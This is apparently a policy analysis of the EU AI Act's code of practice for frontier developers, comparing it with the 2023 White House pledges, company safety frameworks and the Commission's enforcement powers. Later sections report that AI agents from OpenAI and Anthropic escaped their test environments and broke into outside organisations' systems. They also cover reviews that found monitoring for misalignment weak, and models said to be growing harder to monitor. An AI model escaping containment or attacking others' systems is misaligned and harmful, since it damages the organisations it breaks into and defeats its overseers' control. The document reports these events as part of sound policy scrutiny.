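Sceptics have four main arguments, and different people make them.

One is that signing required little change because the companies were already doing most of what they signed. OpenAI and Anthropic practically said so by describing the code as a continuation of their own work. AI Frontiers' article supports the code but likens its two main documents to the safety policies and model cards that companies already had. Papadatos also contrasts the companies' freedom to set their own risk limits with aviation, where the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. No regulator has set such a number for AI, and nobody yet knows how to calculate one for every risk.

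Even if a duty changes nothing while it is easy to meet, it can still affect what firms do when meeting it becomes harder.

A company may want to shorten its testing when a rival releases a stronger model, but that will be harder if it must report on the tests to a regulator. Optimists expect the law to matter most at such moments, so they aren't much troubled if little seemed to change in 2025.

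Another argument is that companies can follow the rules only in Europe. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services or making special European versions. The article also says it is too soon to dismiss the Brussels effect. Those earlier responses are an imperfect precedent because a social network can vary its moderation rules by country without rebuilding anything, whereas an AI developer can't easily do the same with its training data or the security of its weights. They are a better guide to how developers might handle filters, labels and launch dates.

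Sceptics can also point out that Meta refused to sign the code and still kept its access to the European market. Papadatos doubted that even the fines would deter companies, since many frontier developers spend far more than they earn and might treat a fine as one more cost. This seems too pessimistic. The maximum fine grows with a company's turnover, and the Commission has other powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists model recalls among them, and a company with many European customers could easily lose more from a recall than from a fine.

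The law can replace a lapsed promise only if the Commission enforces it, and the sceptics' strongest point is that the Commission has to consider American tariffs. In July 2025, *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act*, by the risk analysis firm RANE, forecast that internal and American pressure would probably force the EU to delay or amend the Act. The EU did both a year later, but the forecast did not hold for the duties on model developers, which the EU left unchanged.

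People who want the code to succeed have the same worry. The European think tank interface wrote that the code's success would depend on political will and the institutional capacity to enforce it. Tech Policy Press had urged the Commission to use its leverage, since it could adopt the code, perhaps in a stricter version, without the companies' signatures. The Omnibus removed that option. In November 2026, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about computing power and test results.

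### The pledges beside the code

How much of the pledges European law could preserve depends on how much the two overlap. The White House grouped its eight commitments under safety, security and trust, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) explains. The table follows that order and uses the fuller wording of the September 2023 text.

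| White House pledge | Counterpart in European law | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models internally and externally | The code's safety chapter | **Code stricter:** outside evaluators must be independent and qualified, with some exceptions, and a company may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable |
| 2. Share information on risks with companies and governments | The code's safety chapter, in part | **Code stricter** on reports to a regulator and incident deadlines; **no firm duty** to share with other companies |
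| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | The code's safety chapter | **Code stricter:** it lists specific security measures, but exempts models weaker than one already available for download |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities | The code's safety chapter, in part | **Mixed:** secure reporting channels and protection for outside evaluators, but bounties only "as appropriate" |
| 5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | Article 50 of the AI Act | **Code silent:** it mentions watermarks only as a possible monitoring tool |
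| 6. Publish reports on capabilities, limits and suitable uses | The code's safety chapter, in part | **Pledge stricter** on publication; **code stricter** on what the regulator receives |
| 7. Prioritise research on risks to society | None | **Code silent** on research priorities, though companies must consider risks to rights and society |
| 8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | None | **Code silent** |

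Five of the eight pledges have at least a partial counterpart in the code. The code is strictest where it requires companies to submit documents to a regulator. Under the pledge on sharing information, companies would "engage closely" with governments, with no deadline for telling them anything. The code requires a signatory to report a death linked to its model within 10 days and serious harm to health or property within 15, with shorter deadlines for incidents involving infrastructure or cybersecurity. The signatory must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

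The code is also more specific about testing and security. Under the White House text, companies should draw on independent experts, while the code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management ties to the company. The code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The pledge calls for an "appropriately secure environment", while a signatory to the code has to plan for, at a minimum, a group of attackers about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

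Public reporting is a weak point in the argument that European law holds firms to their American pledges. The companies told the White House they would publish a report on every significant new model in scope, including its safety tests and limitations. The code requires a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) says that a company may publish its documentation under the transparency chapter in part, in summary or not at all. A developer that stopped publishing detailed reports might therefore break its American pledge and still satisfy the AI Office.

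The two pledges with no counterpart are a smaller loss, because they were too vague to enforce. It would be hard to prove, for example, that a company had failed to help with society's greatest challenges. None of the eight pledges covers copyright, so the copyright chapter, which American companies disliked most, doesn't preserve any promise they made to Washington.

### Where the two sides disagree

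Optimists and sceptics can accept everything in that table but disagree about whether the companies changed their conduct, whether the EU can enforce its rules, and whether American rules now serve the same purpose.

On conduct, the best evidence for the optimists would be a signatory taking a burdensome step after August 2025, for all its customers, that it hadn't already planned. It might give outside evaluators a version of the model without its safeguards, or hold back a release because of test results. The evidence would be stronger if Meta, which didn't sign, had not done the same. Sceptics would expect largely unchanged frameworks, extra paperwork for Europe alone, and companies loosening their commitments when competitors got ahead. Much of the relevant material is confidential, so a lack of visible change would be weaker evidence for the sceptics than it might seem.

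A fine against an American company would support the optimists' view, especially if the Commission stood by it under threat of tariffs. So would a company correcting a problem after a request for information, even if no fine followed. Repeated questions without a decision would support the sceptics' view, as would signs that the AI Office couldn't check the answers it received. The absence of fines could mean either that companies comply or that the Commission is afraid to act, and a few months of enforcement is too short to show which.

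If state law or federal arrangements now require the same tests and reports, companies might keep doing them even if the AI Act disappeared, and European law would deserve less of the credit. That would favour the sceptics, unless American legislators took those requirements from the code, which would be a de jure Brussels effect. The dates and wording of the American rules should help show which happened. Optimists would have a stronger case if the American rules were voluntary, or if they lacked the code's outside evaluations and short incident deadlines. Companies' lobbying is a less reliable guide, because their positions shift. A year after asking California to accept the European code in place of the state's own requirements, OpenAI was asking the state for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

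## Whether signing changed what the firms do

OpenAI is the easiest signatory to check because it published one safety framework in April 2025, three months before the code came out, and another in May 2026, about ten months after it signed. Comparing them shows what OpenAI added but not why, because a California law, SB 53, has also required a published framework since January 2026. The code and SB 53 differ in places, so it is possible to guess where some of the additions came from.

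### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, it defines a "High" level, at which a model needs strong safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it needs them during development as well. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall to see an update. The four reasons OpenAI gave for the revision all concerned the technology or its own experience, not any law.

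The later document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, exists because of regulation. OpenAI writes that under the code it "serves as our publicly available summary of OpenAI's Safety & Security Framework", and it is also the company's framework under the California law. It does not replace the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called "the foundation" of its approach when announcing the new one.

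OpenAI doesn't explain which law prompted which change, so the last column of this table is an inference from what each law requires.

| Subject | April 2025 | May 2026 | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Dropped as a tracked category | A risk category, but with no defined levels | The code |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; autonomy and evasion of safeguards only under research | A risk category with three levels, mostly "exploratory" | Both laws |
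| How much harm counts | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | California |
| Checks after release | New assessment after a significant change | Also a check every six months on whether the model's report needs updating, with exceptions | The code |
| Changes to the framework | Change log attached | Change log and reasons published within 30 days | California, for the deadline |
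| Oversight | A committee of OpenAI's board | Also the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, for EU purposes | The AI Act and the code |
| Outside testing | When OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | No clear change |

Much of the rest is old text under new labels. The new "Tier 2" for biological and chemical weapons is the old High level almost word for word. It covers models that give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Tier 3 is the old Critical level, and the cyberattack tiers also closely follow the earlier ones. In these two areas, the regulations did not change which models OpenAI considers dangerous.

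The clearest sign of the code's influence is that OpenAI put manipulation back on its list of risks. It had removed persuasion as a category only a year earlier, and California's law doesn't require it, but the code does. OpenAI did little more than restore it to the list, though. It calls its approach exploratory and prefers to watch for misuse after release instead of testing models beforehand. That resembles its position in April 2025, when it argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions.

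The code requires clear and measurable thresholds for every systemic risk a signatory identifies, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary in a table on risk analysis. OpenAI's public text has none for manipulation, so it may not meet this requirement. The full framework, which goes to the AI Office, could contain more.

The discretion over outside testing is also hard to reconcile with the code, which requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies. OpenAI may be following that rule in practice, but its framework doesn't mention it.

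OpenAI's 2026 framework omits one of the older framework's strictest promises. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a model reached a Critical level, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the 2026 framework, which it wrote for regulators, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The older framework remains in force, so the promise to halt still stands.

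The additions that most clearly come from the code go beyond what OpenAI had promised Washington. The 2023 White House commitments did not list manipulation among the dangers to test for, and they included nothing like a six-monthly check. Before it signed the code, OpenAI was already testing whether its models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, as it had promised in 2023. The comparison therefore gives some support to the view that European law added new duties, and less to the view that it kept old commitments from lapsing.

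### The other signatories' frameworks

In December 2025 Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It described this as its framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The announcement doesn't mention the European code, and in it Anthropic presents much of the content as an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

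At that time the framework listed cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage or loss of control. By July 2026 Anthropic's (2026) transparency page included harmful manipulation in its description of the same framework. As with OpenAI, the code is the most likely explanation. Yet the capability thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy still covered only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic seems to have added manipulation to the framework, which regulators read, but not to the voluntary policy, which it says reflects best practice.

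Google moved faster. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, from September 2025, introduced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation less than two months after Google announced it would sign. Google had its own reasons to study the subject, so the timing doesn't prove that signing caused the change. Still, three of the most important signatories added the same risk within a year of signing, and the code is the main requirement to do so that they shared.

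Microsoft and Amazon offer less evidence about the effect of signing. Both published frameworks in February 2025 as they had promised in Seoul, not because of the code.

California's law makes it harder to attribute changes in what the firms do to the code, except on manipulation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for companies that shows the overlap. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the code's safety chapter and secondarily on what existing company policies have in common, and METR later adapted it to the California law. A developer could use one text to satisfy both the EU and California, and readers could not tell from most of its sentences which of the two it was written for.

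### Meta and xAI beside the signatories

If signing matters, the signatories' safety practices should look better than Meta's. xAI counts as a signatory on safety frameworks, which leaves Meta as the only large American developer that does not.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the governance provisions in five American companies' frameworks with the code in November 2025. The table summarizes its findings.

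| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the safety chapter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Date of the framework | May 2025 | April 2025 | September 2025 | August 2025 | July 2025 |
| Who decides on release | Chief executive and a responsible officer, then the board and a trust | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | Internal councils approve response plans | Not clearly defined | An unnamed leadership team |
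| Audit | Of security, at a higher safeguard level | Independent security audits for High-level models | Mentioned only as an example | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Oversight | Board and trust | Board committee, which can reverse decisions | Internal safety council | No body identified | Unclear |
| Staff who raise concerns | Anonymous channels, protection from retaliation | Formal policy, with tracked investigations | Not mentioned | May go to government agencies | Not mentioned |

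xAI looks much more like Meta than like Anthropic or OpenAI. The code asks for a supervisory body and an assurance function such as internal audit, but xAI named neither. It also wrote that "the expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks identified" by a benchmark, which leaves it a lot of room to release a model that tests badly.

The two strongest frameworks in the comparison came out before the code was final. If we simply compared signatories with Meta, differences that already existed would look like effects of the code.

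Evidence from 2026 gives even less support to the idea that a signature separates careful companies from careless ones. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, outside researchers examined the risk that AI agents working inside a developer could escape its control. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta took part, although Meta had not signed the code's safety chapter. xAI had signed it but did not take part. This is an odd result if signing the chapter makes a company open to outside evaluation, but it comes from one pilot exercise, and xAI agreed to federal testing in May 2026 while Meta did not.

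Reports on new models don't clearly distinguish signatories from non-signatories either. OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards before they signed. Meta has promised to share information through model cards and research papers, and it ran safety tests on Muse Spark before release. The difference should be in the report that a signatory sends to the AI Office, but that report is confidential.

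Training-data summaries are a poor test of whether signing mattered, because the law requires them from non-signatories too. A good summary from Google or a thin one from Meta would be evidence of how each complies with the law, not of the code's effect. The code's copyright chapter would be a better place to look for an effect, especially on web crawling, though some practices there predate the code or have other sources. Anthropic says on its transparency page that its crawler respects robots.txt, and it cites the G7's code of conduct as the related commitment.

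### How outside graders scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these documents in the most detail, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published that December. All of them worked at SaferAI, including Henry Papadatos, who had praised the code in July. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

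The scores were low, with a median of 18%. The highest and lowest scores both went to signatories of the code, Anthropic with 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere with 8%.

A company that matched the best practice in the sample on every criterion would have scored 54%. This is the study's most useful number because it is evidence against the objection that the graders were asking for the impossible. The gap was especially wide on governance, where the best practices combined would have scored 75% and the median score was 20%. Risk analysis was weaker throughout, and even the best practices combined would have scored only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do parts of it.

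Several of the gaps are in areas that the code covers:

- **Acceptable risk.** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.
- **Unknown risks.** Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories.
- **Loss of control.** Companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.
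- **Independent checks.** Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior risk officer was also zero.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and a firm may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. If a company scored 18%, a regulator or a customer could hold it to very little.

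The study was an early test of the code. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main frameworks still dated from the spring of 2025, and the Commission had promised signatories some leeway at first, so the scores are better treated as a baseline. OpenAI's 2026 framework improves on that baseline in some respects. It has measurable tiers for more risks, a schedule for reviews, and a promise to write a remediation plan if OpenAI finds that it isn't following the code. But it is still full of phrases like "as appropriate", one of the graders' main complaints.

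### Commitments that got weaker

In its December 2025 announcement, Anthropic argued that a transparency law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models got stronger or competition increased. Two months later it issued a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that version dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance that the risk was low.

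*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Calvin's criticisms and the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin also called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the scaling policy, with nothing binding on the company's own use of its models. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as its strict filters on biological questions.

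The EU's binding law was supposed to protect commitments like Anthropic's broader promise to stop alone, but it didn't. The code leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to each company, so it didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping that promise. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework, so it can revise the policy without changing the text that regulators rely on. Companies do have a reason to want flexibility, since one that stops alone may let a rival that doesn't care take the lead.

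The code makes changes easier to see by requiring signatories to keep a log of how and why they updated their safety framework. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without such logs, outsiders can't tell a sensible revision from a weakening of the framework. But the explanation goes to the AI Office, and the duty covers only the framework that a company uses for the code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the voluntary policy, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic sets these thresholds itself, though the new ones aren't necessarily looser.

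OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a different exception, which allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses of this kind with signatories in July 2026. OpenAI left the clause out of the framework it wrote for regulators but kept it in the older Preparedness Framework.

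So far the code has allowed at least one important commitment to lapse and has partly reversed a cut that OpenAI made before signing. The lapsed commitment was more important than the one OpenAI partly restored.

### Compliance for Europe only

Companies were already launching products late in Europe before the code existed. OpenAI released its video generator Sora outside the EU in December 2024 and brought it to the EU nearly three months later, before the AI Act's duties for model developers had begun. A delay after August 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that a company was confining its compliance to one market, unless the delay was unusually long or the company blamed the Act for it. No signatory appears to have publicly cited the code as a reason for withholding a model.

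By contrast, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, describes work since May to supply European cyber agencies, companies and operators of critical infrastructure with its most advanced cybersecurity models. OpenAI was promoting its own conduct, and a programme for selected defenders doesn't show when ordinary customers get a new model. Still, the programme suggests that signing hadn't made OpenAI reluctant to offer its strongest tools in Europe.

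There is better evidence that the paperwork differs between Europe and the United States. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for following the code, and a separate American company is responsible under the California law. For models subject to the AI Act, OpenAI promises to update a model's report when its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. But the risk categories and tiers are the same in both places. Bradford's theory predicts roughly this pattern. Americans get whatever extra testing the code produces, though there may not yet be much of it for manipulation.

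### What the public documents leave out

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report give some idea of how far outsiders can trust what a signatory discloses. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its voluntary policy. The reports explain why it thinks its models are safe enough to keep developing and using, so they are much more informative than a list of commitments.

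Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the internal version of that report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

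The review was fairly light because it relied only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers still came away with a worse view of the monitoring than a careful member of the public would have had.

Two weeks later METR published a deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had given it extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is serious because the code relies heavily on companies' own thresholds.

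This time Anthropic did use its right to redact. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, perhaps even on safety grounds, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

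Anthropic had the highest score in the December study and probably discloses more than most of its competitors. If its public documents are this incomplete, those of other signatories are unlikely to show whether signing changed their conduct. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more can't fully solve the problem, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to have secure access to private information. They define four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice in AI at the lowest.

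The AI Office can judge whether signing changed the firms' conduct better than the public can, because it receives the full frameworks and model reports. Those files could show that a company delayed a release, ran a test it would otherwise have skipped, or strengthened a safeguard after a question from the Office. They could also show that companies submitted documents they would have written anyway. The Office has no equivalent reports from before August 2025, so even it can't make a clean before-and-after comparison.

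## Whether Brussels can enforce the rules on American firms

The AI Office's confidential files restrain a company only if the Commission acts on them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand more documents, test a model itself, order changes, take a model off the European market and fine the developer. By early December it had publicly used only its power to demand documents.

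### What the Commission can do

An investigation normally starts with a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, an official copy of the legal text, the Commission can ask for the documents a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for a misleading answer. A company may have its lawyers write the reply, but it remains responsible for the content.

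If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise it. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through an API and access to source code. In July the Commission adopted procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that provide for much deeper access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, because a company could otherwise watch the tests and learn what the regulator was looking for.

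The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the past year. This could complicate appointments. Christoph (2026) warned in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and that those who are have often worked with the developers.

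The next step is to require the company to act. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure:

- complying with the general duties, such as documentation and the copyright policy;
- reducing a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

Read literally, the second item means that the AI Office must evaluate a model before it can require better safeguards against systemic risk, however bad the company's paperwork looks. The text attaches no such condition to withdrawal, which is odd because withdrawal is the harsher measure. A developer could withdraw a closed model from Europe fairly easily by blocking European users. Withdrawing an open model would achieve much less, because people who had already downloaded the weights could keep running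 it.

A company can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and close the case, but it can reopen the case if the company breaks them. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle without a formal finding against them. The first cases seem likely to end this way, because the company avoids a fine and the Commission avoids a long court case.

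The July rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. A company that received such an order would probably challenge it. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures, so the company could argue that the Commission can't give itself that power in a procedural regulation.

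### What a fine could cost

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of slightly more than $400 billion in 2025. At 3%, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion if the European Commission counts the whole group's revenue, as it does in competition cases. In May, Christoph estimated the maximum at more than €9 billion. The Commission's text of Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for all four grounds for a fine, although Christoph wrote that the ceiling is only 1% for a company that ignores a request for information or denies access to a model.

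The ceiling on a fine is based on turnover in the financial year before the decision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have been growing very fast, so their ceilings rise the longer a case takes.

Actual fines will probably be far below the ceiling. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, so the fine was a small fraction of the maximum.

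A decision could also take years. A company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and it can ask to see the file. Christoph takes the Digital Services Act as the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's first duties taking effect in August 2023, but did not fine the company until December 2025. If an AI case took that long, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before the decision. The Commission could still impose the fine, because it has five years from the infringement to do so, and every formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

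### Who received the first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, a firm that represents model providers in the EU, so he has probably seen some of the requests. They were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company that ignores a "simple" request faces no fine, but Article 91 of the AI Act doesn't distinguish simple requests from other kinds, so ignoring one would be risky.

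According to Mätzler, the AI Office expected companies to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or carry systemic risk, written their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the code or to be complying by other means. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Neither Mätzler nor the Commission has named the companies that received the August requests. Henna Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. She listed three topics:

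- security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of;
- external evaluation;
- monitoring how people use the models.

These are useful questions. For example, the public version of OpenAI's framework leaves outside testing to the company's discretion, and a formal request could show how often OpenAI uses outside testers.

It is not publicly known whether companies that hadn't signed the whole code were among the recipients. Virkkunen's description fits Meta and xAI as well as OpenAI, and the Commission's policy is to send more requests to companies that don't sign. The AI Office's interest in whether companies comply with the code "another way" also suggests that it wrote the questions for these companies as well as for full signatories. So Meta probably received a request. Leaving Meta out would undermine the main incentive to sign, because Meta would have avoided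 the code without getting the closer scrutiny that the Commission had promised.

In May Christoph said the AI Office could begin by questioning all the code's signatories as a matter of routine, or it could wait for something to go wrong. The August requests look more like the first approach, which is a good sign for enforcement, although something had already gone wrong by then.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

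In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and broke into outside organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

A Commission spokesperson said in November, according to Uuk, that the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel had discussed the same problem, along with loss of control over models, at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the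 European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

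Meta, which didn't sign the code, had a similar incident that summer, but there are no public reports of the Commission questioning Meta about it. The Commission may have asked privately, or Meta's model may not have been on the European market. If the Commission pursued only the two signatories, other companies might conclude that signing the code and volunteering documents had brought those two more trouble.

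### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The lawyers Constantin cites think the Act does not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests.

This objection is serious because the exclusion explicitly names testing, and legislators included it so that companies could experiment without involving a regulator. But there are several ways around it.

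One depends on whether the models were already on the European market. The exclusion ends once a model goes on sale, so a company that tests a released model can't rely on the exclusion. Soares says two OpenAI models powered the agent that broke into Hugging Face. If either was available in Europe at the time, OpenAI's position is much weaker. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

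The Commission could also point to Article 55, which requires companies to assess systemic risks that may come from developing a model. If nothing a company does before release counts, it is hard to see why legislators mentioned development. The companies could fairly answer that the duty starts when a model goes on the market and then covers how they developed it. On that reading, a company would have no duty under Article 55 for a model it never released, however dangerous.

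People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strongest when it focuses more on the company's testing methods than on the model that escaped. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe and presumably test them in similar environments with the same staff. If a test environment could not contain one model, that is some evidence that the company tested its other models inadequately too. The Commission would still have to show a failure that affected a model on the market.

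The exclusion also has an exception for testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. This weakens the argument that the exception applies because OpenAI's agent broke into a real company, Hugging Face, since OpenAI did not intend the attack.

The code doesn't resolve the dispute, because the Commission can fine a signatory only for breaching the Act itself. Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, when the Act's duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI might argue that a fine for what happened in July would be retroactive, but that argument wouldn't cover anything the company failed to fix after 2 August.

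The requests for information are less vulnerable to these objections. The Commission can send one if it has a question that bears on compliance, and it can fine a company for a misleading answer even if the incident itself did not break the law. It could therefore learn a lot from the two companies even if it loses the dispute over what the Act covers.

The dispute matters well beyond these two cases because companies use their strongest models internally before release, and some of the worst risks, such as a model escaping or someone stealing its weights, can arise in that period. The 2023 White House commitments on testing and on unreleased weights explicitly covered this period. If a court read the exclusion broadly, European law would enforce less of those commitments than the wording of Article 55 suggests.

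### Is enforcement too slow and too thinly staffed?

In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, including from a political ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. In the November open letter to EU leaders, groups including The Future Society and Pour Demain asked the Commission to follow its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They thought the danger had risen sharply that year because the newest models could carry out serious cyberattacks and some had attacked European IT systems.

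Before the Commission's powers began, other groups had called for early action. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". Four months in, the Commission had sent requests but had not announced any evaluation or required measure.

This is not slow by the Commission's standards. If it opens formal investigations in December or January, it will have taken about as long as it took to act against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA also produced no fines in its first year, but Christoph thinks platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The objection to this comparison is that AI changes faster than social media, so a pace that was adequate for X's content moderation may be too slow for a model that its developer replaces in six months.

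The criticism about staff is stronger. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people in July 2026, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The safety team is well short of the 100 people the safety chapter's drafters had wanted. If the chapter applies to about as many companies as they expected, the team has between two and eight people for each company, each of which can afford far more lawyers and engineers.

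Virkkunen gave slightly higher numbers in a June answer to a member of the European Parliament, counting over 40 people in the safety unit. Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. People without such skills could do little with access to a model's weights. The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support.

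The Commission has proposed 38 additional enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Meanwhile, the office's workload has grown to include supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

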